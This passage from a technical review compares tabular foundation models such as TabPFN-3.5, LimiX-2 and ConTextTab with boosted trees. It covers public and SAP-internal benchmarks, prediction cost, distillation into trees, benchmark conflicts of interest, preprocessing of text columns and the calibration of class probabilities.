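TabPFN-3.5 is 462 points ahead of the best boosted trees, so it should beat them on about 93% of splits. The lead is larger on the 15 datasets with more than 10,000 training rows (693 points) than on the 36 smaller ones (424 points), which goes against the common view that TFMs are mainly for small data.

Elo counts wins but ignores their size. Improvability measures size as the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best model for each dataset. The improvability figures suggest that TabPFN-3.5's error is roughly 10% lower than CatBoost's (0.839 / 0.930 = 0.90). If CatBoost had an AUC of 0.90 on some table (an error of 0.10), TabPFN-3.5 would have an AUC of about 0.91. The advantage is very consistent but modest, and whether it is worth anything to a company depends on how much money is at stake in each prediction.

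The ranking of TFMs changes every few weeks. In mid-September, Le Fil IA's *Nums AI lance Causilo, un modèle de fondation tabulaire* (2026) reported that Causilo had the highest rating of any single model, 1793. The same day, 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026) reported a rating of 1935 for LimiX-2. On 10 November, Kong's *Mitra-v2* (2026) announced that Amazon's new model ranked first among single models.

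On the official board of 16 November, a newer version of LimiX-2 was first with about 1998 points and Kumo Tabular was second with 1971. These figures come from Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a competing model, Seldon, which was fourth of 109 entries with 1904. Seldon's confidence interval overlaps those of all three entries above it, so the order at the top is not settled. The lead over boosted trees is settled, since the top twelve entries were all models with default settings and none was a boosted tree.

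### BeyondArena: later rows, new groups, bigger tables

TabArena's random splits suit a company that wants to fill gaps in old records. They are less suitable for predicting which of next month's invoices will be paid late, because those invoices are all newer than the labelled ones, or for predicting the behaviour of customers with no payment history. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev et al., 2026) introduces BeyondArena to cover such cases. Of its 142 datasets, 103 have random splits and 21 have temporal splits, in which all query rows come from a later time than the context. The other 18 have grouped splits, in which the query rows belong to groups, such as hospitals or countries, that do not appear in the context.

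The wrong split can make a hard problem look trivial. Switching the grouped dataset *musk* to random splits gave almost every model an error of zero and changed the ranking of the models considerably.

The researchers chose the datasets by hand from 1,128 candidates, ranging from 100 to a million training rows. They ran three TFMs (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) without tuning. The eight other models were CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost, two simpler tree methods, a linear model, and two neural networks that need training on each table (RealMLP and TabM). For each of these eight, the researchers tried 25 random settings and used ensembling.

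On 50% of the datasets, TFMs were significantly better than all the other models. On another 20%, at least one TFM matched the best of the others. On the remaining 42 datasets, TFMs clearly lost. The best-ranked method varied with the kind of data:

| Kind of dataset | Number | Best-ranked method |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP |
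| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP |
| Up to 100 columns | 91 | TabICLv2 |
| More than 100 columns | 51 | RealMLP |
| Text columns | 16 | RealMLP |
| High-cardinality columns (over 50 categories) | 30 | CatBoost |

RealMLP and CatBoost were tuned and ensembled in all these cases. Boosted trees come first in only one row, so a company that compares a TFM only with its existing trees may overlook the strongest alternative. The result for grouped data is weak evidence of how the models rank, because only 5% of the pairwise differences there were statistically significant.

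These categories overlap. 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, so a model that does poorly on large datasets will also look bad on temporal data. To separate the effects, Purucker and colleagues ranked 28 entries on every dataset and regressed the best TFM's rank on all the dataset properties at once. They added the newer TabPFN-3 for this analysis.

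| Property | Places lost, property considered alone | Places lost, other properties held fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| High-cardinality columns | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

Only size and grouped splits remain significant in the regression. The apparent weakness on temporal splits almost disappears once size is held fixed. The effect of high-cardinality columns is less clear, since the interval includes both no effect and a loss of nearly five places. A large company's payments table may have millions of rows in date order and thousands of customer numbers. The regression suggests that size would be the main reason for a TFM to lose on that table, but knowing this helps the company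 only if it can manage with a smaller context.

The 100,000-row threshold is approximate, because it is simply where the largest of the study's four dataset size classes begins. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on these large tables, so the main leaderboard uses a default random forest's scores in place of theirs. This does not explain the result, however, because TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 did run on them and still fell far behind.

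### What TabPFN-3.5 changed

Prior Labs, which employs several of the researchers behind BeyondArena, then added more wide, grouped and high-cardinality tables to its synthetic prior. The resulting model, TabPFN-3.5, ranked first overall on BeyondArena in September and improved on TabPFN-3 for every kind of data. Tuned and ensembled neural networks still had the highest ratings on grouped, temporal and large data. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched its best rival on grouped and temporal data.

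TabPFN-3.5's rank on grouped data depends on whether the data includes the column that identifies each row's group. BeyondArena deletes this column from datasets where each row has its own label, as when a hospital's patients have different outcomes, so that models don't learn facts about particular hospitals that are useless for new ones. Prior Labs restored the column for its own models and for TabFM. This raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first (1240 to 1288 Elo) on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, and from ninth to fourth on all grouped tables.

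Prior Labs has a reasonable argument for including the group column. BeyondArena tunes the conventional models on held-out groups, which favours settings that work on new groups. TFMs skip that step, and without the column their input doesn't show which context rows belong together. Purucker and colleagues had already found that TabPFN-2.6 did better without the special treatment they gave grouped data. A company would also normally have the customer or site number in its table.

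On the other hand, Prior Labs tried several ways of encoding the column and kept whichever helped each model most. It used only default settings when testing whether the column helps trees and neural networks, and acknowledges that tuned versions might benefit too. The change in rank also reflects how close the models are, since 48 points correspond to winning 57% of splits instead of half. TabPFN-3.5 has probably caught up with tuned models on grouped tables of this size, but the evidence doesn't show that it has overtaken them. Its first place overall depends much less on how the column is handled, since only 18 of the 142 datasets are grouped.

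Prior Labs also reports that a member of the TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first on each of six other benchmarks, including TabArena and one for tables with text strings. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth on a time-series forecasting benchmark. The most accurate version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, is available only as a commercial service. It beat tuned RealMLP on 96% of TabArena's splits but only 79% of BeyondArena's.

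Newer models have overtaken TabPFN-3.5 on the BeyondArena datasets with random splits. On the official leaderboard of 16 November, Kumo Tabular ranked first on these datasets with 1576 points, and Seldon ranked second with 1518. Neuralk-AI concentrates on them because Seldon does not model temporal or grouped structure.

### What the predictions cost

A TFM saves the search for good settings, but each prediction takes more computation than one from a single tree model. The TabPFN-3.5 report gives median times on TabArena, in seconds per 1,000 rows:

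| Model | Fitting, including any tuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| TabFM | 17.1 | 7.00 |
| CatBoost, default | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,346 | 0.04 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 417 | 2.64 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 2,951 | 11.97 |

The table lists a fitting time for TFMs because TabArena puts every model through eight rounds of cross-validation, which TFM users can skip. Tuning CatBoost takes about 22 minutes per 1,000 rows, but the tuned model then predicts 11 times as fast as TabPFN-3.5. Ensembling removes most of this advantage. The CatBoost ensemble takes 0.34 seconds to predict, only 1.3 times as fast as TabPFN-3.5, and the LightGBM ensemble is six times slower than TabPFN-3.5.

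The timing comparison is somewhat biased toward TFMs. Prior Labs re-timed them after removing overheads such as repeatedly loading the network, but used the benchmark's existing times for trees. The TFMs also ran on a powerful graphics processor (GPU), whereas boosted trees can run on an ordinary one.

For many business uses, prediction time doesn't matter. At its median speed, TabPFN-3.5 would need about four seconds to make predictions for 10,000 open invoices in an overnight run. Speed matters more when each prediction has to arrive immediately, as in a fraud check on a card payment. TabPFN-3.5 can process the context rows once and store the intermediate results. Predicting a new row then takes well under a second, which is still too slow for some payment systems. Long contexts also slow the model down, and beyond about 128,000 rows, doubling the context quadruples the computation time.

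Prediction time depends heavily on the choice of TFM. Neuralk-AI found that among the ten best entries on TabArena, the median time to predict 1,000 rows ranged from under 0.1 seconds to over 8 seconds.

Studies in accounting and biomedicine found a similar trade-off. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) compared models on predicting the change in companies' earnings for the following year. TabFM was more accurate than all the tree models tested, but several of them were faster. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. TFMs were the most accurate family, but trees and tuned neural networks often performed better when training resources or prediction time were limited.

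### Distilling a TFM into trees

Distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large one, is one possible way to speed up prediction. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) used TFMs to produce class probabilities for the labelled rows of a table, then trained boosted trees on those probabilities and the true labels.

If a row is already in the context, the TFM mostly repeats its label, typically giving the true class a probability above 99.9%. Trees trained on such probabilities learn almost nothing beyond what the labels would have taught them. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the rows into five parts and predicted each part using only the other four as context.

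They tested the method on 153 classification datasets:

| Model | Average AUC | Time for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.908 | 151 ms on a GPU |
| XGBoost distilled from TabICLv2 | 0.882 | 1.9 ms on one processor core |
| CatBoost trained normally | 0.876 | 1.2 ms on one processor core |

Tanna and colleagues emphasize that the distilled model keeps 96.5% of the TFM's AUC. That percentage overstates the result because random ordering already scores 0.5. TabICLv2's AUC was 0.032 higher than CatBoost's, while the distilled model's was 0.006 higher, about a fifth of that advantage. The distilled model beat CatBoost on 51% of the datasets. The abstract calls the CatBoost baseline tuned, but the experiments used 300 trees of depth six for every dataset. Tuning CatBoost for each dataset might well erase the 0.006 gap.

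The gain was 0.011 on datasets with at most 21 columns and 0.001 on wider ones. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, TabICLv2 had an AUC of 0.972, below CatBoost's 0.978, and the distilled model's AUC was 0.950. Distillation preserved calibration better than accuracy, with the ECE of the distilled trees on average within about 0.01 of the TFM's.

Distillation also makes a TFM harder to update, because the company has to repeat the whole procedure when new payments arrive instead of just changing the context rows. Distillation is worth trying when predictions must take only milliseconds and the table has few columns. In other cases where speed is essential, tuning an ordinary boosted-tree model is simpler and probably about as accurate.

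### Who runs the benchmarks?

Five of *TabArena*'s seven authors are also listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5. A sixth, David Holzmüller, co-wrote both TabICLv2 and RealMLP. *Beyond IID* names four maintainers of TabArena, all of whom have worked on at least one TFM. SAP has bought Prior Labs, so most of the team behind the main leaderboard has worked on a product that SAP now owns and sells.

There is little reason to suspect false scores. The code and datasets are public, and the maintainers have published results unfavorable to their own models, including the 42 datasets on which TFMs clearly lost. Their competitors hold the top places on both leaderboards. When Nums AI submitted Causilo with a score of 1793, a TabArena maintainer re-ran it and got 1794, according to Le Fil IA.

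The conflict of interest matters more for the many decisions with no single right answer, such as which datasets to include and how long to tune the competing models. For example, BeyondArena tried only 25 settings per conventional model and scored multi-class problems without a recalibration step that would have especially helped trees. Purucker and colleagues disclose both choices, so readers can at least account for them.

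The choice of datasets affects the outcome. BeyondArena contains 20 new datasets that would have met TabArena's selection criteria. TFMs dominate on TabArena's own datasets, but RealMLP beat them on these 20. Conventional models had about the same ratings on both sets, but all three TFMs were rated much lower on the new one. Purucker and colleagues attribute the drop to the new datasets' larger size, greater number of columns and high-cardinality categories. Developers may also have fitted their priors and architectures to TabArena, if only by keeping the changes that raised their scores there. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a TabArena rating probably overstates a TFM's lead on tables unlike TabArena's.

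Rankings among TFMs are at least as unstable. LimiX-2 leads TabArena, Kumo Tabular leads BeyondArena's random splits, and Neuralk-AI's commercial model, Seldon+, leads the company's own private benchmark of 124 classification datasets. The open Seldon model beats Kumo Tabular on 54% of those datasets, but on only 35% to 38% of the splits in the two public benchmarks. A benchmark that a vendor selects and runs itself deserves less weight than a public one, even when the vendor describes it as openly as Neuralk-AI does.

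A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing the models on its own tables, with a temporal or grouped split if its use requires one. But the licence for the free TabPFN-3.5 weights excludes "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions", so a company needs an agreement with Prior Labs before using them in a comparison to choose a supplier.

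## Do benchmark results carry over to company tables?

A high rank on TabArena doesn't guarantee good results on a company's tables. In the largest published comparison, SAP ran several models on 557 prediction tasks from its internal data. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, both strong on public benchmarks, did worse than a random forest with default settings. SAP's ConTextTab, which uses the wording of column names and cells, did well. The way SAP prepared the tables probably explains part of the gap, because a standard text-encoding step closes a similar gap on public data.

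### SAP's internal benchmark

In *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 tasks from business areas such as manufacturing, sales and supply chains. They dropped tasks that a base model solved almost perfectly or on which it improved on a naive guess by less than 20%. The remaining 557 tasks, 491 for classification and 66 for regression, form EGI-Bench (Enterprise-Grade Internal Benchmark). They compared these with 276 public tasks, of which 260 came from six general benchmarks, including TabArena, and 16 from SALT and TabReD, two collections of business data.

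SAP's tasks differed from the general public ones in several ways:

- Most columns contain text, categories or codes, whereas the public tables are mostly numerical.
- The columns are more repetitive. The researchers compressed each table and computed the number of bits per cell. A currency column with EUR in nearly every row compresses to almost nothing, so a very long table may contain little information.
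- Classification targets have more classes, and the classes are less balanced. A target counts as highly unbalanced if its commonest class is more than three times as frequent as the median class.
- Numerical targets are more skewed and have heavier tails. If most orders are small and a few are enormous, errors on those few can dominate the score.
- Training and test rows differ more from each other, which the study calls covariate drift.

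The evidence for drift is the weakest. The study measures it as

drift = (E_train − min(E_train, E_test)) / max(E_train, E_test)

where E is the number of bits per cell after compression. If E is 10 in the training rows and 8 in the test rows, the drift is 0.2, which counts as high. With the two values swapped, the published formula gives zero, although the difference is just as large. Doubling every price would hardly register either. Kim and colleagues also chose the test rows at random wherever a dataset had no predefined split, so those results don't show how well a model copes with changes over time.

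They then ran seven methods on SAP's tasks and on the general, public ones. Three were TFMs: TabPFN-2.5, TabICLv2 and ConTextTab. The others were XGBoost, a random forest, the neural network RealMLP, and AutoGluon, a library that automatically tunes and combines many models. ConTextTab was far ahead of the other two TFMs on SAP's tasks and slightly behind them on the public ones. Only AutoGluon ranked about equally well on both.

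### Who ran the test, and how?

All five researchers work for SAP, which makes ConTextTab, and Schambach also helped develop that model. The more serious problem is that the data are closed, so nobody outside SAP can rerun the models on them with other settings, and at least two of the settings matter.

First, the models' text features were preprocessed differently. RealMLP received features from AutoGluon's preprocessor, while TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 used their defaults, which replace each distinct string with a category code. "Turbine blade" and "turbine housing" might become categories 17 and 408, with nothing to show that they are related. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that default preprocessing could bias the results.

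*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026), by another SAP team, shows how large this bias can be. The team tested TabICLv2 on CARTE and TextTab, two public benchmarks of tables with meaningful text. They gave one version of the model TF-IDF features, which record the short character sequences in each string and give rare sequences more weight. They also tested their own method, CASE, which adds features from a language model that SAP trained further on tables.

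| Model | Accuracy (20 classification tasks) | R² (51 regression tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, default | 75.9% | 56.4% |
| TabICLv2 with TF-IDF | 80.9% | 69.7% |
| ConTextTab | 80.4% | 69.5% |
| TabICLv2 with TF-IDF and CASE | 83.1% | 75.5% |

R² is the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain. The ConTextTab figures are averages of its results on the two benchmarks, weighted by number of tasks. TF-IDF is decades old and takes little compute, but it was enough to raise TabICLv2 to ConTextTab's level. If the same holds for SAP's internal tables, much of ConTextTab's lead there comes from preprocessing that any user could add. But TF-IDF may help less with a company's internal codes than with the city names and film summaries in CARTE and TextTab.

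The second setting is how the models handle many classes. TabPFN-2.5 predicts at most ten classes by itself, so for larger tasks Kim and colleagues used an add-on that splits the problem into smaller ones. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes such workarounds as suboptimal. The add-on would have affected EGI-Bench more than the public benchmarks, because SAP's targets have more classes. Newer models need such workarounds less often, and *TabPFN-3* reports a hard limit of 160 classes.

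Neither setting fully explains the random forest's lead. A random forest can't use raw strings, so unless it received the same text features as RealMLP, it had no better access to the strings' meaning than TabPFN-2.5 did. The scoring rule is another possible cause.

### How balanced accuracy can penalise a calibrated model

The study scored classification by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes. A class with 10 rows therefore counts as much as one with 10,000.

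Suppose a company ships 900 of 1,000 orders from plant A and 100 from plant B. All 750 domestic orders leave from plant A. Of the 250 export orders, 40% leave from plant B, and nothing in the table shows which ones. A perfectly calibrated model gives plant B a probability of 0 for domestic orders and 0.4 for export orders. Its balanced accuracy depends on how those probabilities become a single answer:

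| Rule for choosing the plant | Accuracy | Plant A correct | Plant B correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest plant | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Plant of a randomly chosen similar order | 88% | 93% | 40% | 67% |
| Highest probability relative to the plant's share | 85% | 83% | 100% | 92% |

Plant A is always the most likely, so the calibrated model always picks it and scores 50%, the same as a rule that ignores the data. Copying the plant of a random past order of the same type is less accurate but scores 67%. The best rule for this metric divides each probability by the overall share of its class and picks the plant with the highest result. For an export order, this is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for plant B and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for plant A, so the rule picks B. The first and third rows of the table use the same probabilities.

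All the models in the study face this problem, though not necessarily equally. Random forests grow deep trees by default, and a single deep tree behaves somewhat like the copying rule. Averaging many trees weakens the effect, so it may be small. TabPFN-2.5 can optionally tune its decision threshold to a chosen metric, but Kim and colleagues used its default parameters.

Balanced accuracy also matters more on SAP's data, where 88% of the tasks are classification, compared with 58% of the general public tasks, and the classes are less balanced. It is a reasonable measure for a company that wants to find rare cases, but it scores only the predicted classes, not their probabilities, so EGI-Bench provides no evidence about calibration.

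### The meaning of codes, units and zeros

Preprocessing and scoring can be fixed. A harder problem is that company tables leave out much of what their values mean. In an example from Kim and colleagues, material number 1000023 may be a turbine in one company and a cardboard box in another. Within one company, a TFM can learn from the context rows how orders for 1000023 usually turn out. It can't do that for a material with no past orders, and if the context mixes rows from two subsidiaries that number materials differently, it may average the outcomes for turbines and boxes.

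A text encoder doesn't solve this, because the string "1000023" contains no information about turbines. A column with the material's description would help, but it is often in a different table that someone has to join first. Similarly, a quantity of 5 can mean 5 pieces, 5 tons or 5 hours, and a model can only distinguish these if the export includes the unit column.

Missing values are also hard to recognise. Business software often fills empty fields with a default such as "00000000". TabPFN-3 adds a missing-value flag to a cell only if it contains NaN ("not a number"), so the default would be treated as a real value. This can badly distort a date column. If a company stores dates as numbers such as 20260915 and a tenth of the entries are zero, the zeros greatly inflate the standard deviation. After standardisation (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), January 2025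 and December 2026 differ by only 0.002 standard deviations.

*TabPFN-3.5* describes a change that should reduce this damage. The model also receives each value's rank within its column, and the real dates keep their order and spacing in the ranks however far away the zeros are. But ranks don't show what a zero means. In a column for the date of the last payment reminder, a zero may mean that nobody entered the date, or that the customer never needed a reminder, which is useful for predicting late payment. Somebody who knows the process has to decide which meaning applies and recode the column.

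### How ConTextTab and SAP-RPT-1 use words

ConTextTab keeps most of TabPFN v2's design but changes how cells enter the network. Spinaci and colleagues convert each cell into a vector according to its type:

1. For text and categories, a small pretrained language model produces a vector that represents the meaning of the string. Similar strings get similar vectors.
2. For dates, the network adds up separate learned vectors for the day, the month and the year, which allows it to recognise recurring holidays.
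3. For numbers, it cuts off values beyond the 2% and 98% quantiles, standardises the rest, multiplies the result by a learned vector and adds a constant vector. A NaN cell enters as zero, so only the constant vector remains, and it serves as the missing-value flag.
4. The language model also encodes the column name, and the network adds the result to every cell in that column.

The network then alternates between attention across the columns of a row and attention across rows, as TabPFN v2 does. For regression, the published version outputs one number per row, not a predictive distribution. SAP trained the network on 2.18 million real tables from the web, because simulated tables have no meaningful words. The median table had 750 rows and nine columns, which is much smaller than a typical company table.

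To test whether the words matter, Spinaci and colleagues replaced the text encoding with arbitrary category numbers. On CARTE this lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and R² by 4.8. Replacing the column names with "col1", "col2" and so on lowered accuracy by about 1 point and R² by about 2. Longer column descriptions written by a language model brought no significant improvement. All of this evidence comes from tables about generally known things, which the language model had probably encountered in training.

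The commercial SAP-RPT-1 models follow the same approach. In its model card, SAP (2026) describes SAP-RPT-1.5 as combining semantic embeddings with attention across rows and columns, and refers to the ConTextTab paper for details. For the first version, SAP lists a maximum context of 2,048 rows for the small model and 65,536 for the large one. It recommends at most 256 and 1,024 target classes, respectively, though these are not hard limits.

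SAP also says that SAP-RPT-1 typically predicts better on company data than the specialised models in use for such tasks. An outside test, *Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (Lal, 2026), contradicts this, at least for the open version. Boosted trees beat it in every comparison on three datasets that imitate SAP tables. For days until payment, the average error was 6.2 days for SAP's model and 4.5 for XGBoost. On a data-quality task, XGBoost's lead in AUC grew from 0.015 with 100 labelled rows to 0.036 with 2,048.

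However, Lal generated the data with a program because real customer records are confidential. The relationships in the data are only as realistic as the program, and the product names and codes may not mean anything. The test is therefore poorly suited to a model whose main advantage is that it uses the meaning of text.

### STRABLE: text columns on public data

*STRABLE* (2026) offers a better public test of text handling. It collects 108 real tables with text columns from 33 sources and compares 445 combinations of text encoder and prediction model. Converting the text to numbers and then using a strong numerical model generally worked better than using a model with built-in text handling. TabPFN-2.5 with TF-IDF or another light encoder did better overall than ConTextTab. Large language models were useful as encoders mainly on the five tables dominated by free text.

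This supports the suspicion that default preprocessing lowered TabPFN-2.5's results on EGI-Bench. But ConTextTab came first on STRABLE tables where structured codes were the most common type of text, and company data often contains such codes. The STRABLE paper warns that ConTextTab's training data may overlap with these tables, which would inflate its result.

It is also unclear how closely STRABLE resembles SAP's data. Only 0.5% of its text columns are identifiers, the category that would include material numbers, and 17% are structured codes. Kim and colleagues did not break down SAP's text columns this way. STRABLE's contributors include Kim, several developers of TabPFN and TabICLv2, and three people affiliated with Prior Labs, so both sides have competing interests.

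TabPFN-3.5 now leads STRABLE by a wide margin. According to Prior Labs, the model's most accurate version beat the best rival TFM and the best model of any other kind, each on 98% of STRABLE's splits. The comparison uses the results published with STRABLE, so it leaves out rivals released later.

### SALT and TabReD: public business data

*SALT* (Klein, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) is the closest public equivalent of SAP's internal tables. It contains linked tables of sales orders from a real enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software in which a company records its transactions. The task is to fill in eight fields of an order, including the plant, the shipping point and the payment terms. The data cover three years, during which sales offices and other categories changed. The customer and product columns each have tens of thousands of distinct values.

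*SALT-KG* (Mulang', Sasaki et al., 2026) tested whether adding SAP's official field descriptions improves predictions. It scored eight methods by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct class has the highest probability, 1/2 when it has the second highest, and so on. The average change for each method was between −0.01 and +0.03. This is weak evidence against the value of knowing what fields mean, because a field's description is the same for every row, and a model trained on a single table can't learn much from a constant. None of the eight methods was an in-context TFM.

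The one prominent 2026 result on SALT comes from a vendor, Kumo, which reports 89% accuracy for its KumoRFM 2.0 and 75% for XGBoost tuned by data scientists. KumoRFM uses the linked tables directly, whereas XGBoost needs them merged into one, so the gap could be due as much to how well the tables were merged as to the model. Independent figures may follow, since *RelBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for linked tables, now includes SALT.

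TabReD consists of eight large, mostly numerical industrial datasets with temporal splits and columns that engineers have already prepared. When Spinaci and colleagues tested models on it in 2025, tuned LightGBM and XGBoost had the best average rank (1.25), ahead of ConTextTab (4.12), TabPFN v2 (4.25) and a random forest (6.0). The boosted trees' accuracy was only slightly higher, at 86.0% compared with 85.6% for TabPFN v2 and 85.4% for ConTextTab. TabPFN v2 ranked ahead of the random forest here, unlike its successor on EGI-Bench. This fits the view that text columns and the choice of metric caused much of the trouble on SAP's data.

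There are few results from 2026 on such data, and they cover models that are no longer the newest. *TabDivER* (2026) ran TabPFN v2 and the first TabICL on six TabReD datasets and found that selecting a more varied set of context rows helped TabPFN v2, which has a small context, but made TabICL worse. In *Beyond IID*, TabICLv2 had an error of 0.167 on a table of travel times with 1.25 million rows and a temporal split, compared with 0.157 for boosted trees and 0.163 for a linear model.

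### Newer models on closed company data

No one appears to have published a test of TabPFN-3.5, TabFM, LimiX-2 or Kumo Tabular on EGI-Bench. The study covers TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2. Prior Labs has since addressed differences the study found by raising the class limit, simulating more high-cardinality columns in pretraining and adding the rank features, which also help with skewed columns. TabPFN-3.5 would therefore probably do better on SAP's tasks than TabPFN-2.5 did, particularly with TF-IDF features, but it is not known whether it would beat ConTextTab or a tuned boosted-tree model on those tasks.

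Vendors test on unpublished data. The SAP-RPT-1.5 model card has separate sections on real-world data and public benchmarks, and the TabPFN-3 report has a section on internal benchmarks. Outsiders can't check such results, and a vendor has little reason to publish the unfavourable ones.

SAP is in the best position to find out how much of the original result was due to the data, because it holds the EGI-Bench data and owns both ConTextTab and Prior Labs. A product page on its site already describes demand planning that runs on TabPFN. SAP could rerun the benchmark with the newer models, text features for every method, temporal splits and a proper score such as log-loss. Until then, a company with many text columns should include a random forest and the TFM with added TF-IDF features as simple baselines in its own trial.

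## Are the class probabilities calibrated?

SAP's benchmark scores only the predicted classes, so the evidence about probabilities comes from public datasets. On these, most TFMs are slightly better calibrated than boosted trees when the context and query rows come from the same source. On a typical dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 2 percentage points for a recent TFM and 3 for tuned XGBoost. One study concludes that boosted trees give more trustworthy uncertainty estimates, but its main measure can assign the worst possible score to a perfectly calibrated model if the model is accurate enough.

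### Eleven TFMs on 160 datasets

The largest comparison is TabReliBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026. Its classification half has 160 datasets from the public repository OpenML, each with two to ten classes, at least 200 rows and at most 500 columns. In each of five repetitions, the researchers drew up to 10,000 rows at random and split them evenly into context rows and query rows, so each model had at most 5,000 labelled rows.

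The 11 TFMs ran with fixed pretrained weights and averaged eight passes. There were five baselines: XGBoost and RealMLP, each with fixed and with tuned settings, and BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), an older method that averages many sums of small trees. These are the results on the median dataset for most of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Classwise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
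| TabDPT 1.3 | 90.1% | 0.152 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 90.2% | 0.153 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Causilo | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| TabFM | 90.1% | 0.151 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| LimiX-2 | 90.5% | 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| TabICLv2 | 89.9% | 0.158 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| TabPFN v2 | 89.9% | 0.161 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| TabDPT 1.1 | 89.3% | 0.162 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 88.3% | 0.181 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
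| RealMLP, tuned | 88.6% | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| XGBoost, fixed settings | 88.1% | 0.190 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| BART | 88.0% | 0.189 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Zhao and colleagues also ranked the 16 models on every dataset and averaged the ranks. All 11 TFMs ranked ahead of every baseline on accuracy and the Brier score. The same was true on the two ECE measures, except that TabDPT 1.1 ranked just behind tuned XGBoost.

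The most accurate TFM may not be the best calibrated. LimiX-2 had the best average rank on accuracy but only the fifth best on ECE, where Causilo and TabPFN-3.5 came first and second. The leading models' confidence intervals overlap, so their exact order means little. TabDPT 1.3 has the lowest median ECE, but its developers pretrained it on real datasets, and if any of them are among these 160, its calibration would look better than it is.

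### How much of the gap is real?

An ECE of 0.018 on 10,000 open invoices means that the gaps between the actual and expected number of correct predictions in each confidence group add up to about 180 invoices. For tuned XGBoost, the total is about 290. The improvement is useful, but both figures include sampling noise.

With 15 groups, n query rows and a true accuracy of p in every group, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECE of roughly

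0.8 × √(15 × p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.9, this noise is 0.013 with 5,000 query rows and 0.04 with 500. Zhao and colleagues don't subtract it, and averaging over five splits doesn't remove it, because ECE counts every chance gap as positive. Much of the TFMs' ECE could therefore be noise, especially on the smaller datasets. The difference between the models is better evidence than either figure alone, because all the models predicted the same rows.

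The comparison somewhat disadvantages XGBoost. The researchers set aside a fifth of its training rows to choose when to stop training and which settings to use, and didn't retrain it on all the rows afterwards, whereas the TFMs used every row as context. XGBoost also received categories as arbitrary numbers. The study doesn't include CatBoost or LightGBM, or combine several tuned settings as TabArena does. A more carefully built tree model would probably narrow the gap.

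Calibration varies much more between datasets than between TFMs. TabPFN-3.5's ECE was below 0.008 on a quarter of the datasets and above 0.050 on another quarter, a far larger gap than that between any two models in the table. A company therefore can't assume that its own probabilities will be off by the median of about 2 percentage points.

It is also hard to tell which TFM is best calibrated on a particular table. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each model's ECE on a dataset deviated from the value expected from the model's average and the dataset's difficulty. With a single random split, they estimate that only 41% of the variance in these deviations was repeatable, and the rest came from the choice of split. Averaging over five splits raised the repeatable share to 78%. They could barely predict the deviations using 62 properties of the datasets, such as size and class balance.

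### A study that favours boosted trees

De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *High Performance, Low Reliability*. They compared four older TFMs with XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and several simpler models on 112 datasets from the TALENT benchmark, again with at most ten classes and 10,000 rows. They held back 20% of the training rows and used conformal prediction to produce sets of classes with a target coverage of 90%.

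They then measured coverage separately for sets of each size, because average coverage can hide poor coverage at some sizes. Suppose single-class sets contain the true class only 60% of the time and five-class sets always do. Average coverage could still be 90%, but users would naturally trust the single-class sets most, and 40% of those would be wrong. The **size-stratified coverage score** is the lowest coverage at any set size, so a higher score is better.

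| Model | AUC | Size-stratified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.637 |
| Logistic regression | 0.823 | 0.578 |
| LightGBM | 0.864 | 0.544 |
| XGBoost | 0.862 | 0.540 |
| CatBoost | 0.864 | 0.532 |
| TabPFN v1 | 0.874 | 0.517 |
| Mitra | 0.877 | 0.500 |
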